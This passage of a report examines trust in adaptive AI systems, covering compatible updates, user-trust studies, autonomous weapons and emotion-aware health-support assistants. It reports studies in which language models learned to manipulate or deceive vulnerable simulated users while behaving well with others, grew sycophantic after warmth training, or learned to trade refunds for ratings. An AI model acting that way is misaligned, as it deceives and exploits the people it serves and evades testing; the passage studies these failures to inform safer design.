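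Bansal and colleagues score an update's compatibility by the share of the old version's right answers that it preserves. In the earlier example of an update from 90 to 92 per cent accuracy, the new version kept 86 of 90 right answers, so it would score about 96 per cent. They also retrained models for three high-stakes classification tasks, including predicting reoffending and deaths in hospital, and found that ordinary methods did not produce compatible updates.

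Ordinary training minimises a measure of error, *L*. Their remedy is to minimise *L* + *λD* instead, where *D* is the same measure counted only on cases that the old version got right. A larger *λ* gives fewer new errors but somewhat lower overall accuracy. The developer has to choose *λ*, and the right value depends on how many users know the old version well.

The method assumes that previously correct answers are still correct. If the law changes the meaning of "faulty", the developer must relabel the old cases before training, or the training will preserve answers that are now wrong.

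### Showing people that a system learns

Cramer (2010), in *People's responses to autonomous and adaptive systems*, studied 43 people who used spam filters at work and found that training a filter made no difference to how much they trusted it. Some of the filters followed fixed rules and others learned from the user's corrections. Many people put a great deal of effort into training their filters, but their trust depended more on whether they noticed and understood what the filter was doing.

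On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated the filter's usefulness at 5.3 on average and its dependability at 3.2. They rated the dependability of the training process higher, at 4.3. The two dependability scales used different questions, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with people believing that the filter learns from their corrections while still checking the junk folder.

Cramer also had 60 people use a program that recommended works of art based on their ratings. One version gave no explanation, one explained each recommendation, and one showed how certain the program was. The explanations made people accept more of the recommendations but did not increase their trust in the program. Showing the program's certainty affected neither. When asked, 32 people said they would let the program choose six works for them, and 28 preferred to choose for themselves. Since the task was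 a matter of taste, the experiment can't show whether people accepted the right recommendations. Designers of a diagnostic system would need to know this, because an explanation that makes people accept more bad advice as well as more good advice is dangerous.

Evidence that an algorithm learns seems to make people more willing to use it. In an online experiment published by Benedikt Berger and colleagues in 2021, 452 people made forecasts with the help of an adviser. People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes relied on it less, but seeing it improve over time countered this. In seven preregistered studies reported in 2023, Taly Reich, Alex Kaju and Sam Maglio found that people avoided algorithms partly because they assumed that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. Drawing attention to an algorithm's ability to learn made people more willing to use it.

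These experiments measured how willing people were to rely on a system, not how well they judged when to rely on it. An improving record is decent evidence that the learning has worked so far. But Kongsilp's shopping model improved for about six days and then lost the whole gain, so a shopper who watched only the first week would have seen the kind of progress that encourages reliance. The statement "this system learns from its mistakes" is even weaker evidence, because it also applies to systems that learn the wrong things.

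Liebherr and colleagues cite studies in which users responded more to a fall in an automated system's reliability than to an equal rise. After a brief, minor lapse, some users ended up trusting the system more than before. False alarms reduced trust more than missed events did. This is worrying for a system that warns of sepsis, where a missed case can be far worse than a false alarm.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users objected, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In a 2026 study, Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts about the change. Some people had built their working routines around GPT-4o, others were attached to it as a companion, and the lack of choice helped turn private complaints into a campaign. The posts show that users can experience an upgrade as the loss of something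 they relied on, but they don't show how typical these reactions were or whether people's trust in GPT-4o was justified.

### Roff and Danks on knowing why

If users can't keep up with what a changing system will do, perhaps they can understand what it is trying to do. Heather Roff and David Danks developed this idea for autonomous weapons, most fully in their 2018 article *"Trust but Verify"*. In the slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they distinguish "thin" from "thick" trust. Thin trust requires only knowing what something will do, so it suits equipment in familiar conditions. Thick trust requires knowing why someone will act, and it carries over to new conditions. Soldiers can have thin trust in a rifle, but they need thick trust in one another because a battlefield changes quickly and no training covers every situation.

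The weapons Roff and Danks discuss can choose targets without an operator, recognise changes of context and make plans that go beyond the immediate goal. People want such systems because they can make correct choices that people would not expect. *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* (Danks, 2017) gives the example of a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human player would have made. But the same freedom makes the system's behaviour hard to predict, so thin trust is hard to establish.

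Thick trust is also hard to develop, because people infer one another's reasons from their actions, and this works because they think in roughly similar ways. An autonomous car does not make decisions the way its passengers do. When a ball rolls into the road, a human driver slows down in case a child follows it. The car may detect only an obstacle and swerve around it at full speed. A passenger who had seen the car avoid a hundred obstacles would have no reason to expect this. Danks concludes that nobody can develop interpersonal trust in such a car simply by watching it drive. For systems of the near future, Roff and Danks accept the paradox that more autonomy leads to less trust.

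They suggest three remedies and think all three may be necessary. A specialist handler could work with the machine, as handlers do with military dogs. The whole unit could train with it, at boot camp or on low-stakes missions. The armed forces could also change how they develop and buy such systems, so that everyone involved understands them.

One objection to Roff and Danks's argument is that it requires too much predictability. An insurer cannot predict which houses will burn down, but it can set a premium. A hospital may reasonably rely on a model whose individual answers surprise its doctors, provided the model's error rate is low and well tested. Such reliance is reasonable where testers can sample the conditions of use. Their argument is stronger for war, where an enemy deliberately creates conditions that nobody sampled.

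It is harder to say what evidence would show a user why a system acts as it does. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks says that in a novel situation people need to know what the system prioritises, how it "values the world" and which actions are available to it. An operator can test for priorities if she chooses the cases carefully. For example, the returns assistant might prioritise giving customers accurate answers or pleasing them. Most conversations fit both descriptions, because accurate answers usually please people, so only cases in which the truth is disappointing can distinguish the two. If the assistant answers accurately in all of 299 such cases, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of such cases. Customers could not run this test themselves, but they could read the result.

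Such knowledge may become outdated as the system keeps learning. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o changed this priority in a single release, and Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent learned to associate refunds with high ratings without a new release. Trust based on a friend's character outlasts trust based on her habits because character usually changes more slowly, but retraining can change a system's priorities and habits together. The remedies may not last either. A dog's temperament stays the same after a visit to the vet, but a weapon may come back from maintenance with new software, and the handler and the unit would then have to train with it again.

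Roff and Danks separate autonomy in planning from autonomy in learning, and their argument works better for the first. A frozen system that makes its own plans can surprise people, but its priorities stay the same, so what people learn about them stays useful for as long as the system is in service. With a system that learns, the most durable item on Danks's list is the set of available actions, because people can hold it constant outside the part that learns. Customers who know nothing about the returns assistant's priorities can still know that it cannot pay a refund after 400 days.

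### What users should get with each change

These findings support five requirements, some much better than others. The examples in the table concern the hospital's adaptive medication alert.

| Requirement | Example | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Stable behaviour in cases that users depend on | Alerts for a listed set of drug combinations stay as they are unless pharmacists approve a change | Direct: compatible updates improved joint performance in Bansal and colleagues' game, and incompatible ones reduced it |
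| Notice of changes | Doctors learn before Monday which combinations will no longer interrupt them | Indirect: Cramer's participants were influenced by how well they understood their filters |
| A record of what changed | Pharmacists can look up which version showed an alert on a given day, and how it differed from the one before | Little: the case for it is mainly practical |
| A choice to defer updates | A ward can keep the old version until the end of a busy month | Little: the protests over GPT-4o show demand, not benefit |
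| Retraining of users | Doctors practise on prescriptions that the two versions treat differently | Indirect: players in the game had to learn where the software failed, and an update could make that knowledge wrong |

The hospital can keep behaviour stable only in cases it has identified. It could ask doctors which alerts they never double-check, and check the logs for alerts they accept within a second or two. A new error would do most harm in these cases. If the alert learns in use, a fixed program like the one for warfarin has to keep the alert's behaviour stable in them.

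A notice should tell users what to do differently. "Accuracy has improved from 90 to 92 per cent" gives a doctor nothing to act on and may encourage her to check less. "The software now misses some interactions in patients with kidney disease, so check those yourself" is more useful, though a hospital that knows this should first consider whether to release the update at all. Microsoft's 2019 guidelines for human–AI interaction also recommend that designers tell users about changes and limit disruptive ones. But users would soon ignore 52 notices a year, like the forty daily alerts. It would be better to send a notice only when a change affects what users should check, and to put other changes only in the record.

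What people hear about a system before using it affects how they behave. Jieun Lee cites an experiment in which drivers who had received information promoting trust in an automated car paid less attention than other drivers. A release note written as advertising could also make users less attentive.

Software could also try to detect misplaced trust as it arises. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates how much a person trusts it, mainly from whether they adopt its answers, and compares this with an estimate of how trustworthy it is. If the gap is too wide, the chatbot shows a warning and adjusts its response. The design called for explanations when people trusted the chatbot too much. In 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, however, corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases where they occurred, which is a very small sample. The estimate of trustworthiness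 also started from a general benchmark, which Ding and colleagues consider a flaw. This flaw could be serious after an update, because a new version may score better on the benchmark but do worse at the user's own task.

Comparing an adaptive system's advice with fixed rules may give users a steadier basis for deciding when to rely on it. *Whether to trust* (Frame, Coulthard and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-month pilot in which ten adults received advice on how to sleep better. One recommendation came from a model trained on each person's own data, and another came from rules approved by sleep experts. People could see where the two agreed and where following the trained model would take a "leap of faith". Ten people are too few to show that this improved anyone's judgement. But the idea suits adaptive systems because the rules stay fixed, so users can see when the model has moved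 away from them, provided the rules are good enough to be worth comparing with.

Users who can defer updates can finish a piece of work with the version they know. But, like local adaptation, deferral leaves less evidence about each version, and old versions may contain known dangers. A sensible rule would let users postpone ordinary updates until a stated date but would not let them postpone urgent safety repairs.

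According to *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a UK Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 requires people who work with AI to be suitably qualified and experienced, and requires assessment of a system to continue throughout its life. A qualification earned on one version of an adaptive system may not be enough for the next.

Practising on ordinary cases is a slow way to learn about an update. If the new version gives wrong answers in 4 of every 100 cases that the old version got right, a doctor needs to see 74 such cases at random to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting one of the new errors. A trainer who has the record of changes can show her ten of them in ten minutes. The trainer should also include cases that the update has corrected, because users respond less to improvements and may otherwise go on checking answers that no longer need it. The session should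 include ordinary cases too, so that the doctor does not conclude that the software is usually wrong.

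## Systems that read and respond to emotion

An emotion-aware system infers a person's emotional state and adjusts its behaviour to it. Pharmacists largely agree on which prescriptions are dangerous, which lets a trainer pick out useful cases, but people agree much less about who is upset. The system therefore has to act on an uncertain judgement, and its reply may change the person's feelings before anyone has checked whether that judgement was right.

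### From signal to effect

A system that reads and responds to emotion receives a signal, such as a face, a voice or a text message, and infers a state from it, such as "distressed". It then chooses a response, which affects the person. Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025), in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, list four similar abilities: sensing an emotion, explaining it, responding to it and adapting to new contexts. They set aside whether a machine can feel anything. They count the effect on the person as part of the skill, so under their definition a system that uses someone's sadness to sell them things is less emotionally intelligent than one that helps. The chatbot company Inflection AI funded their work.

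Suppose a health charity wants a text-message assistant to support people with heart disease. It could build the assistant in two ways.

| Step | Scripted version | Version that learns from each person |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A number from 0 to 10 that the person types each evening | Everything the person writes |
| Inferred state | "Low" if the number is 3 or less | A trained model's estimate of how likely the person is to be distressed |
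| Response | A message that nurses wrote, with the offer of a call | A reply from a language model, in the tone that has worked best with this person |
| Effect on the person | Does not alter the script | Shapes the person's next message, which the assistant learns from |

All three conditions for justified reliance become harder to meet. The charity can state exactly what the script should do, and a tester can try all 11 numbers in a minute. But that statement stops at the third step and doesn't cover the charity's aim, which is to help people cope better. A script can follow every rule and still make them feel worse. For the learning version, someone also has to define distress, decide which replies are acceptable, and say how the assistant should affect a person's mood over several months.

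Evidence about the effect of the replies is also hard to collect. A set of labelled messages tests only whether the assistant infers emotions correctly. To learn whether its replies help, the charity has to ask people how they are weeks later, preferably through someone other than the assistant.

Evidence also becomes outdated faster, because the people change. A message that comforts someone on the first evening may annoy them on the thirtieth, even if nobody has edited the script. With the learning version, the assistant changes too, and each person has their own version of it. After 30 evenings without a bad reply, the charity can exclude only failure rates above about 9.5 per cent for that person, and even this assumes that the assistant stayed the same throughout.

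### What a face can reveal

Some companies have tried software that tracks job applicants' faces during interviews. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a large review of the research behind such products. They concluded that the software might detect facial movements but did not detect their psychological meaning, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019). In the studies they reviewed, angry people scowled only about 30 per cent of the time, and people also scowled for other reasons.

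*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, a study from 2021, reports the results of a later meta-analysis of whether six emotions each produce a typical facial expression. The meta-analysis combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The correlation between the predicted expression and the emotion averaged 0.31, and the predicted expression appeared in about 22 per cent of emotional episodes. At that rate, software that recognised every predicted expression would still miss about 78 of every 100 episodes.

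Defenders of basic emotion theory, which holds that a few emotions have characteristic expressions everywhere, attribute these weak links to other influences on the face, such as social rules about what to show, efforts to control feelings, and differences in facial muscles. In 2021, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues published evidence for the theory. They used a neural network to find 16 kinds of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each expression tended to occur in particular situations, and about 70 per cent of these associations held across 12 regions of the world.

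That result supports a link between facial expressions and situations across millions of videos, but it does not show what a particular person in a video felt. People can decide whether to rely on a detector without settling the dispute, because under either theory the camera records a smile when a patient smiles out of politeness.

People also use their faces to comment on what others do. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, a 2023 review, gives examples such as an "angry" face that condemns a remark and a "happy" one that appeases someone. In the experiment in *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, Japanese participants could produce all the standard expressions when they copied photographs, but when they responded to imagined situations, they clearly produced the predicted face only for happiness and surprise.

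### Who decides the right answer

Reading emotion from text avoids the problems with faces, but people still have to label the emotions. Suppose ten people read the message "Fine, I'll manage." Six label it "sad" and four label it "calm", so the test set records "sad". A system that answers "calm" is then marked wrong, although four of the ten readers chose the same label.

Researchers disagree about what emotion labels should describe. Parks and colleagues compare theories that recognise six or eight basic emotions with others that place every feeling on two scales, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. In Barrett's theory, the same bodily sensations can be anxiety in one situation and excitement in another. Parks and colleagues conclude that emotion labels are open to dispute and want test designers to report how much their labellers agreed.

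Culture adds to the disagreement. The position paper *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj et al., 2025) contrasts the subtle, indirect expression of emotion common in Japan with the more direct style common in the Netherlands. An assistant trained on Dutch messages might therefore miss the distress in a reserved Japanese one.

A system that learns from each person could compare a new message with how that person usually writes, which is an advantage over applying one standard to everybody. But if someone was already depressed when they started using it, the system would learn to treat depression as normal for them.

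The charity can avoid part of the problem by basing its requirements on what people say. "Offer a call whenever a person writes that they cannot cope" is easier to check than "offer a call whenever a person is distressed", although it will miss distressed people who don't say so.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose the charity buys a detector that flags 80 per cent of distressed people and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 are distressed on a given evening, the detector flags 40 of them and 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of its 230 alarms, about 17 per cent, are right.

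The same detector's alarms would be right much more often on a crisis line, about 63 per cent of the time if 30 per cent of callers were distressed. A supplier's test results from one service are therefore a poor guide to what share of alarms will be right in another. For half the alarms to be right among the charity's users, the detector would have to raise no alarm for nearly 96 per cent of the people who are not distressed.

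Repeated checks make the problem worse. If errors on different evenings were independent, someone who felt fine all week would have a 79 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

How much this matters depends on how the system responds. A false alarm that prompts the question "Would you like to talk to a nurse?" takes a few seconds to resolve, but one that sends an ambulance is expensive. The question also serves as a second test. If the answers were as accurate as the detector and independent of its errors, 32 distressed people and 38 others would still be flagged, so 46 per cent of the remaining alarms would be right. The charity would then miss 18 of the 50 distressed people, compared with 10 with the detector alone.

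If the service reduces the share of distressed people from 5 to 2 per cent, the share of alarms that are correct falls to about 7.5 per cent, even though the detector has not changed. Nurses might conclude that the detector had broken, and an assistant that learned from their complaints might become less sensitive even though the service was helping.

### When the reply changes the next measurement

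An emotion-aware system responds to a person's feelings, and its responses affect those feelings in turn. For example, an assistant might end the evening with either a long, soothing chat or a short one that encourages the person to phone a friend.

| Result | Long chat | Short chat and a call to a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Mood at the end of the chat, out of 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Chance that the person returns the next evening | 90 per cent | 50 per cent |
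| Average mood after a month | 4 | 6 |

If the assistant's reward is the person's mood at the end of the chat, it will learn to prefer the long one. If the reward is continued use, the preference will be even stronger, because people return for an average of ten chats in a row with the first approach and two with the second. Neither reward reflects the last row. People who feel better stop writing, so their improvement never appears in the assistant's data. The charity could detect the difference by randomly assigning a small group of people to the two approaches and having a nurse phone everyone a month later.

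Evidence supports several parts of this loop. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, reports that language models often earn higher ratings when they match a user's stated view. It also describes a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In the study's experiments, people who had discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

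In experiments reported in 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and some models learned manipulative or deceptive ways to earn approval. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved well with everyone else. A test on average users would therefore have missed the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiments do not show how often this happens with people.

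The evidence on dependence itself is weaker. In a 2025 trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it more reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness over a week, but a week is too short to rule out later dependence.

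Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, suggest changing the reward. Their system would add points for engagement and for a response that suits the person's emotional state, then subtract points for safety violations:

reward = *w*₁ × engagement + *w*₂ × emotional fit − *w*₃ × violation.

It would also keep the expected total emotional and ethical harm below a limit *d*. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it.

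The separate limit on harmful replies is useful because no amount of engagement can compensate for exceeding it. But it relies on the same uncertain reading of emotion as the rest of the system, and it limits only the average rate of harm. If it allowed one harmful reply per 1,000 conversations, then 10,000 conversations could include ten, all sent to the same lonely person. The charity would also need a limit for each person.

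### Training a model to be warm

Designers often want a support assistant to sound kind. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training a model to sound kind changes its other behavior. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had a language model rewrite ChatGPT's replies more warmly, and trained five models on the result. The rewriting instructions, which also appear in the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, required the language model to keep every fact while "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings.

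The researchers then asked the original and the warm models questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. They repeated the questions, adding a personal remark or a false belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
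| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for the plain questions. For a support assistant, the figure for sadness is probably the most relevant. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. A developer who ran only those tests could have missed the damage.

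To check whether any retraining would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so warmth seemed to be responsible. The Nature version's title is more cautious than the preprint's, with "can reduce accuracy" in place of "makes them less reliable".

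In an October 2026 reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute the explanation. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations of the same kind. One version of the training data kept ChatGPT's original replies unchanged, and this neutral training often did as much damage as warm training. One model's mathematics score fell from 39 to 25 per cent after neutral training but rose to 41 after warm training. Its score on common falsehoods fell from 74 to 65 per cent after either kind of training. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between the long, casual conversations used in training and the short factual questions in the tests.

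They then built a smaller training set that resembled the test tasks. A version with a warm tone throughout did far less damage in mathematics, but the same model's score for honesty under pressure fell from 50 to 27 per cent. When the tone suited the task, for example firm towards false beliefs and warm only for emotional support, the score fell less, to 42 per cent. The share of replies that resisted flattery rose, but only from 3.7 to 9.6 per cent.

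These results weaken the case against warmth but do not remove it. The two teams used different neutral or cold replies, different models and very different amounts of data, so neither result refutes the other. Both show that training meant to change a model's manner can also change its answers. The charity should therefore test the model on factual questions in emotional messages, such as "I feel awful, so I've stopped my blood thinner. That's safe for a week, isn't it?" The scripted assistant would reply with the same sentence from a nurse no matter how sad the person sounded.

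### Emotional cues and misplaced trust

A friendly manner can also affect how people judge a system. In *Human or Machine?*, Bailey (2025) asked 43 people to work out where photographs had been taken, with advice from an AI and from what they believed was a human teammate. The AI was right 90 per cent of the time for some participants and 60 per cent of the time for others. Its messages contained face emojis, other emojis or no emojis.

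Emojis made the AI somewhat more likeable and raised ratings of its performance, but they did not significantly increase trust, although the thesis's abstract suggests that emojis can increase it. More worryingly, average trust was about 64 out of 100 for the reliable AI and 65 for the unreliable one. Each participant used only one of the two, so they could not compare them directly, but they saw the correct answer after every photograph.

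Bailey's next experiment, with 31 people, varied the style of the AI's messages, which were friendly or formal and long or short. The style matched the participant's preference, was the opposite of it or was random. It was set in advance, so the AI did not adapt during the task.

| Style | Trust when the AI was right 90 per cent of the time | Trust when it was right 60 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
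| Matched | 73 | 71 |
| Random | 75 | 69 |
| Opposite | 64 | 61 |

People trusted an AI that used their preferred style no more than one that used a random style, but using the opposite style lowered trust by about ten points when the AI was reliable. Making the AI wrong four times as often lowered trust by only three to six points. The groups were small, and everyone in the matched group preferred a friendly style while most of the opposite group preferred a formal one, so the size of the style effect is uncertain. If the effect holds, an assistant that learns a person's preferred style could avoid losing their trust without becoming more accurate.

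Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, explains why emotional cues from software could mislead people. A driver who breaks down on a deserted road will probably trust a stranger who sounds concerned more than one who offers help in a flat voice. This is reasonable because people who show compassion usually have some motive to help. Similarly, a friend who seems to feel guilty about gossiping is more likely to stop. Software can produce the same words without the motive, and Masotti calls this missing connection between expression and motive the Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap.

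One possible remedy is to remind users regularly that the system has no feelings. Masotti doubts this would work well, because people are polite to computers even while denying that computers have feelings. In one study, researchers showed children the inner workings of a robot called Cog, and within minutes the children were competing for its attention again.

Another remedy is to make the system's behaviour match the emotions it displays. If it tells users it will always be there, its owner would have to guarantee that it will be. Masotti points out that emotional signals mean different things in different cultures, and that an owner can change or close the service, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4o. Users of the companion app Replika reported great distress when its owner removed some features.

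Masotti argues that most current AI systems are not trustworthy on any major philosophical view. Even a reader who rejects that claim can accept that an apology from a machine is not evidence that it will do better. The charity could therefore require that the assistant never promise what the rest of the system cannot deliver. For example, the assistant could say "I won't mention your father again" only if a stored rule then blocked the subject.

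*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,343 people who use AI for emotional support, which found that they trusted a system more if it seemed humanlike, personal and private. None of these qualities shows that its advice is good. The paper also cites a trial in which up to 79 per cent of participants followed a language model's advice after one 20-minute session, with no measurable gain in well-being two to three weeks later.

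### What adaptation can offer

The best argument for adaptation is that the same reply can help one person and hurt another, and a script can distinguish only the cases its designers anticipated. A cheerful message, for example, may encourage someone who is slightly worried but insult someone who has just had bad news.

Trials of systems that respond to emotion have found health benefits. In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues reported a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that writes its own replies, with 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks of use, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 per cent and anxiety symptoms by 31 per cent, significantly more than among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations. Because the comparison group had no chatbot, the trial cannot show how much of the benefit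 came from Therabot's responses to emotion.

In a 2017 trial with 70 students, Kathleen Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that two weeks with Woebot, a largely scripted chatbot, reduced symptoms of depression more than an electronic book did. No trial described here compares a fixed support assistant with one that learns from each user.

In 2010, Sidney D'Mello and colleagues compared two versions of a computer tutor, one of which responded to students' boredom, confusion and frustration. The responsive version helped students who knew little about the subject, mainly in their second session, but it did not help those who knew more. Adapting to emotion can therefore be useful, but designers need to find out which users it helps and when.

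### EU rules and a trial certification

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads the exceptions narrowly, so an employer could not use such a system to monitor staff for burnout. The ban would cover D'Mello's tutor in an EU school if it inferred students' emotions from their faces.

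Elsewhere, emotion recognition is a high-risk use. From 2 December 2027, providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. Anyone who uses such a system must also inform the people exposed to it, except in some lawful uses against crime.

The Act's definition covers only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The charity's assistant would fall outside this definition as long as it read only what people wrote, though people would still have a right to know they were talking to a machine. If an update let the assistant judge tone of voice, it would become a high-risk system. The Act also bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, whatever data they use.

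Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried to self-certify a facial emotion recogniser from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They used a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer and covered two of the catalogue's six subjects, reliability and fairness.

The rebuilt version of the original model chose among anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 54 per cent of the time. Its average confidence was only 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent of a model that rated all four emotions equally likely. The published accuracy figures had not revealed this low confidence. With a larger model and better data, accuracy rose to 68 per cent and confidence to 79 per cent. If the confidence figure covers all predictions, the model had gone from underconfident to overconfident,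 because its confidence now exceeded its accuracy.

The new model met the researchers' minimum accuracy of 60 per cent. It was right for about 70 per cent of white faces and 62 per cent of African-American ones, a gap the researchers considered acceptable. For people over 70, accuracy was only 46 per cent. The researchers did not correct this because they could not find more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience. The second reason would not apply to a charity for heart patients, many of whom are older.

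Autischer and colleagues stress that passing does not establish legal compliance, because the official European standards were still incomplete and the catalogue cannot replace the required conformity assessment. Their tests compared the model's answers with labels on photographs. Tests on still photographs cannot measure how each scene in the installation changes the expression that the camera records next.

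### Requirements for a support assistant

The charity's two versions need different requirements, although some of the differences are small.

| Subject | Scripted assistant | Assistant that learns from each person |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the person | Use only the number that the person types | Treat every inferred emotion as a guess that the person can correct; report accuracy by age, language and culture |
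| Alarms | Offer a call at 3 or less, and whenever the person asks | Keep both scripted rules, whatever the assistant has learned; add the detector's alarms only if nurses can handle the false ones |
| Medical facts | Nurses approve every sentence | Take facts from approved text; test each new version with sad, angry and mistaken messages |
| What counts as success | People's well-being at a follow-up after one and three months | The same follow-up; never reward time spent, return visits or thanks alone |
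| Dependence | Limit the number of messages each evening | Set the same limit outside the part that learns; review people whose use keeps rising |
| Emotional language | No claim to have feelings, and no promise the charity cannot keep | The same, with checks on each reply before the person receives it |
| Change | Test every edit, and ask users whether old messages have become tiresome | Keep an approved version for each person to return to, and limit how far their assistant may move from it |
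| Closing the service | Give notice and another source of help | The same, with more notice for people who use it heavily |

In both columns, the offer of a call is safe only if a nurse is free to make it.

The charity could also combine the two by scripting the evening question, the alarms and the medical facts, and letting the assistant learn only what time of day suits each person and whether they like long or short messages. In Bailey's experiment, most of the gain came from avoiding a style that people disliked. The charity can get much of that gain without inferring any emotion, by asking people on the first evening which style they prefer.
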